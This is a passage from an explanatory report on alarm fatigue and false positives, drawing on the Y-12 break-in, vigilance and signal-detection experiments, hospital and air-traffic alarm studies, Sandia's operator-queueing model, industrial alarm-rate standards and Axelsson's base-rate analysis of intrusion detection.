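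The new system also made assessment harder because its maps included unnecessary details such as parking lots, and its location labels differed from those the operators knew. By October 2011, users had listed almost 200 problems, 36 of them critical to the system's operation. Project managers postponed dealing with them until after the switch, and security officials were told not to raise them at daily project meetings. A later review estimated that Y-12 would need about $300 million to fix the system fully, though NNSA said the true cost was unknown.

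### Alarm fatigue as an explanation

The guards' individual failures fit alarm fatigue to very different degrees.

| What went wrong | Cause given by the Inspector General | Fit with alarm fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody promptly sent an officer | Possibly complacency | Good |
| An officer silenced an alarm without looking outside | None specific to this act | Good |
| An officer missed the protesters on camera | Broken fixed camera and misunderstood rules | Partial |
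| Guards took hammering for maintenance | Poor communication about night work | Weak |
| The first officer did not secure the area | None specific to this act | Weak |

Even the two failures that fit alarm fatigue well have other possible explanations. It was the middle of the night, and a tired guard might silence an alarm without looking even at a site where most alarms were real. The officer at the camera may have suffered from the vigilance decrement or misread a poor picture. Investigators could have narrowed this down by comparing the guards' behaviour that night with how they had handled earlier alarms, but no such comparison is public. The case for alarm fatigue would be much stronger if the guards had once checked every alarm and stopped as false positives increased.

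Frequent nuisance alarms do not always lead to neglect. Representative Cory Gardner told the same hearing about his visit to a nuclear missile base where tumbleweeds and drifting snow set off alarms several times a day and staff checked each one. This is weak evidence, since the staff knew a congressman was watching and had far fewer alarms than Y-12. But it suggests that the number of alarms and the ease of checking them may matter as much as the share that are harmless.

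The changes after the break-in do not settle the question either. Y-12 repaired its cameras, retrained its guards, increased patrols, replaced managers and reduced false alarms at almost the same time, so any of these could explain a better response afterwards. To isolate the effect of false alarms, researchers have to vary how often the alarms occur and keep everything else the same, which is much easier in a laboratory than at a weapons plant.

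## Experiments on people who watch for rare events

In laboratory experiments, people miss more events the longer they watch and the rarer the events are, even without an alarm system. They also answer fewer alarms when many are false. Evidence from workplaces is more mixed. Nurses seem to respond more slowly after many needless alarms, but a study of air traffic controllers found no such effect.

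### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched for German submarines on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. Submarines appeared as small blips on the screen, and even trained, motivated operators missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his results in 1948.

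Mackworth replaced the radar with a pointer that moved around a blank dial, one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and volunteers had to report these double jumps. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, no more than 1% of the pointer's movements were double jumps.

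*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter, reports that when volunteers spent two hours watching for rare events, their accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. In later studies of this decline, called the vigilance decrement, at least half of the final loss occurred in the first 15 minutes. Limiting shifts to two hours would therefore do little to prevent it.

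Volunteers who took a half-hour break after their first half-hour recovered completely. Another group performed worse while waiting for a telephone call, but they detected many more signals when the caller urged them, after an hour, to try harder. Mackworth gave a third group a second display, which supposedly showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, and told them to expect more signals while it was there, but this made no difference.

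The telephone call may have worked because of its message or because it interrupted the watch. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) count the call as an interruption. They conclude that Mackworth's breaks and feedback helped, but that urging people to be attentive did not.

### Seeing less or reporting less

A watcher can miss a signal because they cannot tell it from the background, or because they noticed something but did not think it worth reporting. Signal detection theory separates these by treating the watcher like a sensor with a threshold. The watcher's sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart signals and harmless events seem to them. If both kinds of impression follow normal curves of equal width, then:

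d′ = z(detection probability) − z(false positive rate)

Here z(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. Suppose a watcher detects 84% of signals and wrongly reports 2.3% of harmless events. The two z values are 1 and −2, so d′ is 3. If the watcher raises their threshold by half a standard deviation, they detect only 69% of signals and wrongly report 0.6% of harmless events. They miss about twice as many signals as before, although they can tell signals from harmless events just as well.

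Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which change causes the vigilance decrement. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed it to a stricter threshold, while Jane Mackworth and her colleague Taylor measured a loss of sensitivity.

Greater caution and lost sensitivity are hard to tell apart because most watchers make almost no false reports. If a watcher who makes none becomes more cautious, their false reports cannot fall any further, so the only visible change is a drop in detections, which looks like lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment by Thomson and colleagues that avoided this problem. Volunteers looked for the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words, which for one group included the names of other animals that were easy to confuse with the targets. The researchers compared responses to the targets and the confusable names, and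 found that thresholds for reporting a target had risen but sensitivity had not fallen.

Klein and Feltmate accept that some apparent losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but they do not accept that sensitivity never falls. They also stress that watchers may look away or daydream. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report that one recent analysis found stricter thresholds, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention, but that later studies using the same method confirmed only the stricter thresholds and the lapses.

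Thresholds may rise because watchers expect too many signals at first, then report fewer until their reports match the true rate. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this idea. If it is right, part of the decrement comes from watchers correctly learning that signals are rare, which rest would not undo. This learning is unlikely to be the whole cause, though, because Mackworth's volunteers recovered fully after a break.

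The size of the decrement also varies greatly with the task. In one experiment, watching three displays at once made the decrement worse, with losses from the first signal. In others, people who monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours showed little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. An employer can't assume that the half-hour figure from Mackworth's clock applies to a different job.

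### The prevalence effect

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one. When only 1% of the images did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

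The effect depends on how often targets appear as well as how long someone has been looking. Searchers who almost never find anything tend to give up sooner on each image and to want stronger evidence before they report a target. Mind wandering also contributes. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of images among 60 members of the public, and concluded that mind wandering was the main cause of missed rare targets.

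Trained professionals also show the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites earlier studies that found it in radiologists and in officers of the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at US airports. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence of targets well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

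For an operator who assesses alarms, prevalence is the same thing as precision, because it is the share of the alarms in front of them that are real. False positives may therefore cause misses even among operators who carefully check every alarm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that operators miss real alarms at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found:

| Detector | Detection probability | Precision | Real alarms the operator recognises | Harmful events caught overall |
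|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 95% | 1% | 70% | 66.5% |
| High threshold | 80% | 50% | 93% | 74.4% |

The detector with the high threshold misses more harmful events, but the site as a whole catches more of them. Real operators and alarms could behave quite differently, so these figures aren't a basis for choosing a threshold. But they show that a lower threshold can make a site less safe even when nobody ignores an alarm.

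### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the baggage screener decides whether to flag the bag, a message reveals that the threat was fictional and whether they caught it.

Fictional threats, like staged intrusions at a guarded site, make it possible to measure misses. Unlike the NRC's sensor tests, they also test a person's judgement, without warning them first. The estimates for individual screeners are rough. A screener who catches 45 of 50 inserted images has a measured detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. The result also applies only to threats that resemble those in the software's library.

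It is much harder to establish whether the practice helps screeners find real threats, because a trial would turn up too few to compare. The laboratory evidence is only moderately encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the prevalence effect, including slowing searchers down and having them work in pairs. Only one attempt helped searchers find more rare targets. In that one, searchers had short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between longer periods of rare ones. This also increased false positives, which at an airport would mean more needless bag searches.

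Inserted images probably do not work just by making targets more common. If software adds a threat to one bag in 50, targets appear in about 2% of bags, and Wolfe's volunteers missed many targets at similarly low rates. Feedback may matter more. The 2025 research on motivation found that false feedback and intrinsic motivation each reduced the prevalence effect. Practice with frequent signals may also have lasting benefits. In *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who first trained with frequent signals did better in later tests than people who trained with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in the test.

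### False warnings and ignored alarms

Designers of safety systems often set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything serious. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and blames it for the large number of false alarms in most safety-related workplaces. (Psychologists use "false alarm" for any false positive, whatever its cause.)

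The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect of false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, called it off, and later warned them again. Their bodies showed weaker signs of fear after the second warning. However, Breznitz was measuring fear, and a person can respond to an alarm without being afraid.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task that required coordination, and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. The other 10% answered either all of the alarms or none.

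Matching responses to precision in this way may seem sensible, but it works badly if people can't tell which alarms are real. Out of 100 alarms, of which 25 are real, a matcher answers 25 and on average catches only about six of the real ones. A person who wants to minimise losses should answer an alarm whenever:

precision > cost of checking / cost of ignoring a real alarm

If checking an alarm takes five minutes and ignoring a real one does as much harm as losing 100 hours, answering every alarm is worthwhile as long as more than one in 1,200 is real. If a missed alarm does less harm relative to the time a check takes, ignoring them all may be best. Answering a random quarter of them is never better than the better of these two options.

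Operators do better when they can check an alarm before deciding what to do. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran experiments in a simulated chemical plant, with alarm precision between 10% and 90%. Participants who could not check alarms ignored many of them when precision was low. Participants who could look up the underlying information ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. But they began to ignore alarms again when their other task became harder. The guards at Y-12 had lost this means of checking because their fixed camera had been broken for months.

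Some experiments do not find that people adjust to precision. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) reports driving experiments in which false positives made people less willing to use warnings of road hazards, but participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low. Other driving simulator studies have found similar compliance at different false alarm rates.

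### Whether false positives do more harm than misses

Researchers use the word compliance for acting on an alarm, and reliance for trusting that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds. In theory, false positives should reduce only compliance, because they give operators reason to doubt alarms, and misses should reduce only reliance, because they give operators reason to doubt silence.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in four groups. They reported the experiment in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that preceded their 2007 journal article. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 scored trials, the gauge went out of its safe range and the student had to report it.

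One group had no help, and another had a voice alert that was always right. A third group's alert caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alert never gave a false alarm but caught only eight failures. Both imperfect alerts were right in 60% of trials, and students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Precision of the aid | Failures students detected | Trials without a failure in which students reported one | Students' d′ |
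|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 96% | 7% | 3.20 |
| Prone to false positives | 56% | 93% | About 30% | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 100% | About 96% | 18% | 2.61 |

Students with no aid had a d′ of 3.03, so the aid that gave false positives was worse than none. The aid that missed failures lowered d′ by less, and its difference from no aid could have been due to chance.

Students whose aid raised many false positives still detected 93% of the failures, so the familiar story about crying wolf does not describe these results well. Their scores fell mainly because they accepted about a third of the false alerts and reported failures that had not happened.

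They also did worse at following the target with the joystick. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error before any alert or failure in each trial, so it shows where students put their attention while the aid was silent. The average error was 243 for the group with many false positives and 182 for the group with many misses, against 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The aid with many false positives never missed a failure, so students using it had no need to check the gauge during silence, but apparently they did. The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant, so the evidence that false positives are worse than misses comes from the gauge task.

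In an experiment with student pilots, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found that as alerts about nearby aircraft became more prone to false positives, pilots complied with them less but did better on a tracking task that stood in for flying. Perhaps they paid less attention to the alerts and more to the controls. False positives can evidently take attention from other work if people respond by checking more, or free attention for it if they give up on the alarms.

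### How reliable an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled earlier experiments and estimated that people do worse with an automated aid than without one if the aid is right less than about 70% of the time. Many designers have since treated 70% as a minimum.

The true figure is very uncertain. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (*Separation Management*, 2012) repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. They estimated it at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%.

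A bigger problem is that reliability here means the share of all the aid's decisions that are correct, including decisions not to raise an alarm. When harmful events are rare, a detector can therefore score well even if almost all its alarms are false. For example, if one event in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that catches 95% of harmful events and has a false positive rate of 1% is right about 99% of the time, but fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

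Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with Conflict Probe, a program that warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close. It comfortably passed the 65% mark when they counted every time it correctly gave no warning, and failed when they counted none of them. They also looked for a minimum precision or a maximum false positive rate, but found no statistically reliable relationship between either measure and how much an aid helped people. The 70% rule therefore can't be used to decide what share of a monitor's alarms should be real.

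### Nurses and needless alarms

Hospitals offer some of the best field evidence because patient monitors sound so often. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 alarms in a neonatal unit in Kenya, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. Waiting 30 seconds before sounding would have prevented most of those alarms without changing the threshold. But nurses would have learned of every lasting problem 30 seconds later, and the delay could also have silenced short alarms that mattered.

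In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) used video to study how nurses reacted to alarms. They observed 36 nurses for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. Among alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ordinary ward needed no action.

The researchers then timed how quickly nurses responded to alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They grouped the response times by how many needless alarms the same patient's monitor had raised in the previous two hours: fewer than 30, 30 to 79, or at least 80. Nurses responded more slowly in each successive group, both in intensive care and on the ward.

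Alarm fatigue would produce this result, but the researchers could not rule out other causes. A nurse whose patient's monitor sounds 80 times in two hours may already be overworked, or may have just checked the patient and have good reason to think the next alarm can wait. Nearly all the alarms needed no action, so a slower response was usually harmless, and the study was too small to show whether it hurt patients.

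Efforts to change nurses' behaviour have had modest results. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* describes intensive care nurses who received a manual on handling alarms. After they received it, the share of their responses that were ineffective, such as silencing an alarm without finding its cause, fell from 61% to 53%.

### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

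Air traffic controllers get an alert when radar suggests two aircraft are about to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied 497 of these alerts at five facilities. They used radar tracks to work out whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how long the response took.

Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or respond later, and that aircraft did not lose their required separation more often there. They concluded that the cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts make people complacent, appeared to be absent.

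This is most likely because controllers do not depend on the alerts. They already watch the same aircraft on radar, and they often acted before the alert sounded. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how false alerts affect someone who relies on alarms to know where to look. A guard watching hundreds of metres of fence, or a nurse outside a patient's room, is much less able to notice a problem without an alarm.

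The alerts were also fairly precise. Slightly more than half were true, whereas only about one alarm in 100 on the children's ward needed action. Even a false alert about two converging aircraft can draw attention to something a controller would want to know, so it may undermine trust less than an alarm set off by a loose wire.

The study might also have missed a real effect. With only five facilities, a correlation between their average false alert rates and response times would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The facilities may also have differed in traffic, training and staffing, which could have hidden a moderate effect.

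Other measurements suggest that needless alerts are common in air traffic control. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts at facilities that handle aircraft en route, and 44% at facilities that handle aircraft near airports. It estimated that 91% of en-route warnings that an aircraft was too low were also nuisance alerts.

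A stricter test would need a facility where almost every alert is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes such a facility, which manages upper airspace in West Africa. Experts judged 313 of its 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. According to the paper, controllers could start to disregard such alerts. However, they received only about one a day, so they may have had time to check them all despite a precision below 1%.

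## How many alarms one operator can handle

Even operators who mean to check every alarm need enough time to do it. The air traffic controllers in West Africa got about one alert a day, but a large guarded site can produce thousands of alarms, and operators may have to check harmless ones before they reach one set off by an intruder.

Bandlow, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization*, built a model to calculate this wait. Most of them worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US nuclear weapons programme. They complain that analyses of physical security often ignore the operator. The usual methods assume that operators are ready to assess an alarm the moment it sounds and never ignore one, which makes a site look safer than it is.

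### From alarm to interruption

In the model, sensors send alarms to one or more operators. If every operator is busy, new alarms wait in a queue, and the operators handle them in order of arrival. Guards then need an average of 70 seconds to reach the intruder, with a standard deviation of 7 seconds. Bandlow and colleagues add the average wait and the handling time to this travel time. The guards succeed if they arrive before the intruder reaches the target.

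The handling time has three parts: 45 seconds to assess the alarm, one second to switch to it from other work, and a "trust delay" for operators who have stopped trusting the alarms. The trust delay is zero for operators who receive up to 960 alarms a day, 10 seconds for those who receive 961 to 1,920, and 20 seconds for those who receive more.

In the model, a sensor tuned to detect 30% of intruders produces about one alarm a day, and one tuned to detect 90% produces about ten.

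Bandlow and colleagues had no data from real operators, so they call these values "notional". The results are useful for seeing how alarms, staff and guards affect one another, but they don't predict how well any real site would do.

### Why waits grow so steeply

An operator who receives 40 alarms an hour and spends 46 seconds on each is busy about half the time. Some alarms still have to wait, because they arrive irregularly and can come while the operator is dealing with another. As the operator gets busier, there is less free time to catch up, so each backlog lasts longer and the next cluster of alarms is more likely to arrive before it is cleared.

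For one operator and alarms that arrive at random, the standard formula is:

average wait = *S* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *C*²) / 2

*S* is the average handling time, and *ρ* is the share of the operator's time spent on alarms. *C* measures how much handling times vary (their standard deviation divided by their average), and Bandlow and colleagues set it at 0.1. The steep growth comes from dividing by 1 − *ρ*, the share of the operator's time that is free. The fraction *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) is 1 when the operator is busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%.

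Suppose an intruder needs 130 seconds to reach the target after setting off an alarm. With one operator, the paper's handling and guard times and no trust delay, its method gives:

| Alarms per day | Operator's time occupied | Average wait | Chance of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | About 0% | 0 seconds | 98% |
| 272 | 14% | 4 seconds | 92% |
| 544 | 29% | 9 seconds | 74% |
| 816 | 43% | 18 seconds | 29% |
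| 960 | 51% | 24 seconds | 7% |
| 1,800 | 96% | About 9 minutes | Almost zero |

So the chance of stopping the intruder can fall sharply even while the operator still has plenty of free time. This example has only 14 seconds to spare, and a site with longer delays could handle more alarms.

The table exaggerates the drop at higher alarm rates, though, because the method adds the average wait to every response. At 960 alarms a day, the operator is free 49% of the time. An intruder's alarm that arrives then doesn't wait, so the true chance of interruption can't be much below 48%. At 272 alarms a day, the table overstates the chance. One alarm in seven has to wait, for 27 seconds on average, which is usually long enough to make the guards late, so the true chance is nearer 88% than 92%.

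Handling times at a real site probably also vary much more than 10%. In the earlier example based on Y-12's broken cameras, an operator had 200 alarms a day, of which 180 took 30 seconds each and 20 took ten minutes each. If the operator can do nothing else during those ten minutes, alarms occupy only 20% of the day, but an alarm waits 53 seconds on average. The average wait would be 11 seconds if handling times had the same average but varied as little as in the Sandia model.

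Bursts of alarms are an even bigger problem. In the earlier example of a 20-zone perimeter, 40 alarms a day would keep one operator busy about 2% of the time, with an average wait of half a second. But if a gust of wind sets off all 20 zones at once, the last alarm waits almost 15 minutes. Bandlow and colleagues assume that alarms are independent of one another, so their averages do not apply when wind sets off many zones together.

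### When better sensors make a site less safe

The first site in the paper is a square 400 metres across, with three fences and 272 sensors. At the highest sensitivity, the sensors produce 2,720 alarms a day. An operator who needs 46 seconds for each alarm can clear at most 1,878 a day, so with one operator the queue keeps growing and the chance of interrupting an intruder falls to zero. With three operators, the chance is 99.92%.

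More sensitive sensors always helped teams of three to five operators. They helped one or two operators only up to a point, after which the harm from extra alarms outweighed the benefit of extra detection. By the paper's figures, a lone operator with no trust delay can just keep up with sensors that detect 70% of intruders (1,632 alarms a day), but not with sensors that detect 75% (1,904 alarms a day).

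The trust delay makes this worse, because an operator who hesitates over one alarm also holds up all the alarms behind it. When a lone operator's load passes 960 alarms a day, the ten-second delay raises the average time between alarm and decision from 70 seconds to 103.

Bandlow and colleagues also report that this time was well above 45 seconds even for the larger teams. That is hard to reconcile with the standard formula, which gives three operators an average wait of about three seconds at 2,720 alarms a day. Bandlow and colleagues note that their approximation works best for tens of operators, but they used it for five or fewer.

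They then compared two designs for a site with two fences, where the goal was to interrupt at least 80% of intruders. One had 324 sensors. The other had 184, because it left an area around the fences without sensors to avoid nuisance alarms from people working there. If operators assessed every alarm correctly, the smaller system met the goal with two operators and was much cheaper. If operators recognised only 60% of real alarms, the smaller system could never meet the goal. The larger system could still meet it, but performed best with four operators, at a cost of $105 million over ten years. A buyer who overestimates the operators' accuracy could therefore choose the wrong design.

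The same system cost $115 million with five operators, which suggests that each operator adds about $10 million over ten years. That figure covers more than one person, because an "operator" in the model is a post staffed day and night. A week has 168 hours, so each post needs at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

The number of posts a site needs depends on how busy it is willing to keep its operators:

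posts = alarms per day × handling time in seconds / (86,400 × target share of time occupied)

Handling 2,720 alarms at 46 seconds each would take at least 1.4 posts, or two in practice. exida's *Evaluating Alarm System Performance in a Multi-Operator Control Room* describes a company that considered it normal for operators to spend 40% of their time on alarms, and good for them to spend 10%. At 40%, the Sandia site would need four posts and about 17 people. At 10%, it would need 15 posts, and reducing the nuisance alarms would almost certainly be cheaper than staffing them.

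### Limits for industrial control rooms

Chemical plants, refineries and power stations have used numerical alarm limits for decades. The best known come from EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association first published in 1999, and ISA-18.2, a standard of the International Society of Automation. Hollifield's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* gives the usual limits for one operator as ten-minute and daily rates, and the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines when an alarm flood begins and ends.

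| Level | Alarms per ten minutes | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to be acceptable | 1 | About 150 |
| Maximum manageable | 2 | About 300 |
| Flood begins | More than 10 | No daily limit |
| Flood ends | Fewer than 5 | No daily limit |
| Sandia model, no trust delay | Up to 6.7 | Up to 960 |
| Sandia model, ten-second trust delay | Up to 13.3 | Up to 1,920 |

Bandlow and colleagues cite both documents as the basis for their categories, but an operator in their model can receive three times the control-room maximum without losing any trust. They derived their upper limit from the number of 45-second assessments that fit into 24 hours without a break, and they acknowledge that their queue calculation showed this limit to be too high.

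The limits also differ because the operators do different work. The IChemE Safety Centre expects a plant operator to take about ten minutes to understand an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant recover, while a security operator may only need to look at a camera. Even in a control room, an alarm can't keep the operator busy for the full ten minutes, because two alarms in that time would then be impossible to manage. Hollifield points out that operators can do some steps for several alarms at once.

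A good daily average can hide dangerous periods. Hollifield gives an example in which an operator averaged 138 alarms a day over a week, within the acceptable limit, but received 118 alarms in one 40-minute flood and 134 in a 30-minute flood. If the operator could handle ten alarms in ten minutes, the two floods contained 182 more alarms than the operator could handle. The standards therefore also limit the time a system spends in flood to less than 1%.

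The limits have less evidence behind them than their precision suggests. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, reports that they rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that sat on the committees. Experiments came later, including *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010), in which 39 volunteers using a pipeline simulator did much worse with 20 alarms in ten minutes than with 10.

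In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju (2011) repeated the test with 25 working pipeline and refinery operators, who each faced up to 30 alarms per ten minutes for an hour. Their response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, they averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate, 15 alarms in ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds at the highest. Thirty alarms in ten minutes leave only 20 seconds for each, which would explain why a queue formed.

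These results suggest that the everyday limits of one or two alarms are cautious, at least for alarms that are simple to handle. But the volunteers had no other duties, and an hour in a simulator can't show how someone would cope over a full shift. The results are better evidence for the flood threshold, since the less experienced volunteers' performance broke down between 10 and 20 alarms.

### Telling overload from fatigue

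Suppose a security operator receives 70 alarms an hour and spends 46 seconds on each. Alarms then occupy 89% of the operator's time, and an alarm waits more than three minutes on average. This operator is overloaded, and adding a second one would cut the average wait to about six seconds.

Suppose an operator receives only 20 alarms an hour but ignores half of them because nearly all alarms are false. Alarms already wait less than eight seconds on average, so a second operator would save very little time. If the second operator also learns to ignore half the alarms, the two will still miss half of the real ones.

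Alarm fatigue can also hide overload. If the operator with 70 alarms an hour starts to ignore half of them at random, the average wait for the rest falls from more than three minutes to 19 seconds. A manager who looks only at response times would see a great improvement, even though half of all intruders would get past the operator. Managers therefore need to count the alarms that nobody assessed as well as measure response times.

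Whether operators ignore alarms because of fatigue or because they lack time often depends on how long each alarm takes to handle. In 1998 explosions at a gas plant in Australia killed two people, and HPOG's *Alarm handling* reports that operators there had routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day. If each alarm had taken 46 seconds, 400 of them would have taken one operator about five hours, and fatigue would be the better explanation. If each had needed ten minutes of undivided work, they would have taken 67 hours, and one operator would have had to ignore most of them. During one incident the plant produced 12 alarms a minute, which would give one operator five seconds for each, too little to investigate it properly even if they trusted it.

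Experiments can separate the effect of the pace of alarms from the effect of the share that are real. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton presented alarms every one, four or eight seconds and made 2%, 6% or 10% of them targets. The pace affected how many targets people detected, but the share did not. This fits the idea that people miss alarms because they are overloaded, though the experiment tested a fairly narrow range of shares.

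The result was different when targets were much rarer. In *Human Factors in Security*, Speed, Woo and colleagues had student interns look for a perfect letter T among similar shapes in 1,000 trials. For one group of 13, only the last trial contained a target, and only one person found it. This suggests that spare time alone won't help operators recognise the one real alarm in a thousand, although searching for letters is different from assessing alarms, and one target per person is very little evidence.

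Speed and colleagues, who also worked at Sandia, watched the developer of an alarm console try to follow the site's procedure, which required the operator to record a cause for every alarm through a series of menus. When several alarms came quickly, this recording overwhelmed the developer. A simpler form would have shortened the handling time, and so the queue, without changing the sensors or staff.

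### How operators change under load

The biggest omission in the Sandia model is how operators adapt. Bandlow and colleagues let operators hesitate but did not let them skip alarms, rush or deal with the most urgent first. Hesitation lengthens the queue, while skipping and rushing shorten it at the risk of missing an intruder. The professionals in Buddaraju's experiment maintained their response times for important alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones, which an operator in the Sandia model cannot do.

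The model also wrongly makes the trust delay rise with the number of alarms each operator receives, whether or not those alarms are real. With three operators, each gets about 907 alarms a day, just below the limit of 960, and the delay disappears even though the share of false alarms has not changed. The model therefore probably overstates how much extra staff would help.

Bandlow and colleagues planned to add alarm priorities and operators who silence alarms without assessing them. They also wanted data on how well operators recognise intruders on video, including the effects of long watches.

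Later research has supplied only parts of this. *Effectiveness assessment of improvement measures in physical protection system monitoring center* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) estimated how alarm priorities, training and other measures affect assessment and guards' response times at a nuclear plant. The estimates came from judgements of each factor's importance, converted into numerical weights, rather than from timing operators at work. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used control-room operators' recorded behaviour to predict whether they would respond correctly to alarms. A similar approach might show when a security operator is starting to struggle, but the alarms in that study call for different decisions from security alarms.

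Sandia itself made the closest attempt to fill the gap. In *Characterizing Human Performance*, Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021) showed people videos of alarms at a simulated perimeter and varied how often an intruder appeared. They had hoped to test security professionals but could recruit only from Sandia's general staff, and only 12 people took part. The intruders also turned out to be too easy to spot. The participants' bias towards answering "no threat" still followed roughly the expected pattern, but the experiment could not provide realistic miss rates to replace the model's assumptions.

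## Intrusion detection on computer networks and the arithmetic of rare attacks

Stefan Axelsson, then a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, gave the best-known demonstration that rare attacks lead to low precision. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), he argued that the false positive rate, rather than the detection probability, limits a detector's usefulness. He expanded the argument in a journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is forgetting how rare something is when judging what a positive test means.

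### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson imagined a small organisation with a few dozen workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably had other duties. Its computers log about a million audit records a day, each describing a single action. He assumed one or two attempted intrusions a day, each showing up in about ten records. With two intrusions a day, about 20 of the million records come from an intruder, a base rate of 1 in 50,000.

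He then treated every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them harmful. Putting these numbers into the precision formula gives:

| False positive rate | False positives per day | Precision if it detects every intrusion | Precision if it detects 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
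| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% |

At least 98% of a detector's alarms are false even if it wrongly flags only one harmless event in 1,000. Raising its detection probability from 70% to 100% barely reduces that share, but each tenfold cut in the false positive rate reduces it substantially until most alarms are real.

The reason is easier to see if the formula gives the ratio of real to false alarms instead of precision:

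real alarms / false alarms = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *d* / *f*

Doubling the detection probability *d* improves this ratio as much as halving the false positive rate *f*. But if a detector already catches 70% of intrusions, *d* can rise by a factor of only 1.4, while *f* could fall by a factor of 1,000.

This argument is about precision, but misses still matter. A detector that catches 70% of the intrusions in Axelsson's example misses more than 200 a year, whatever its false positive rate. Almost every event that raises no alarm is harmless, so Axelsson saw no cause for concern when the detector raised no alarm. But 99.998% of events would be harmless even with the detector switched off.

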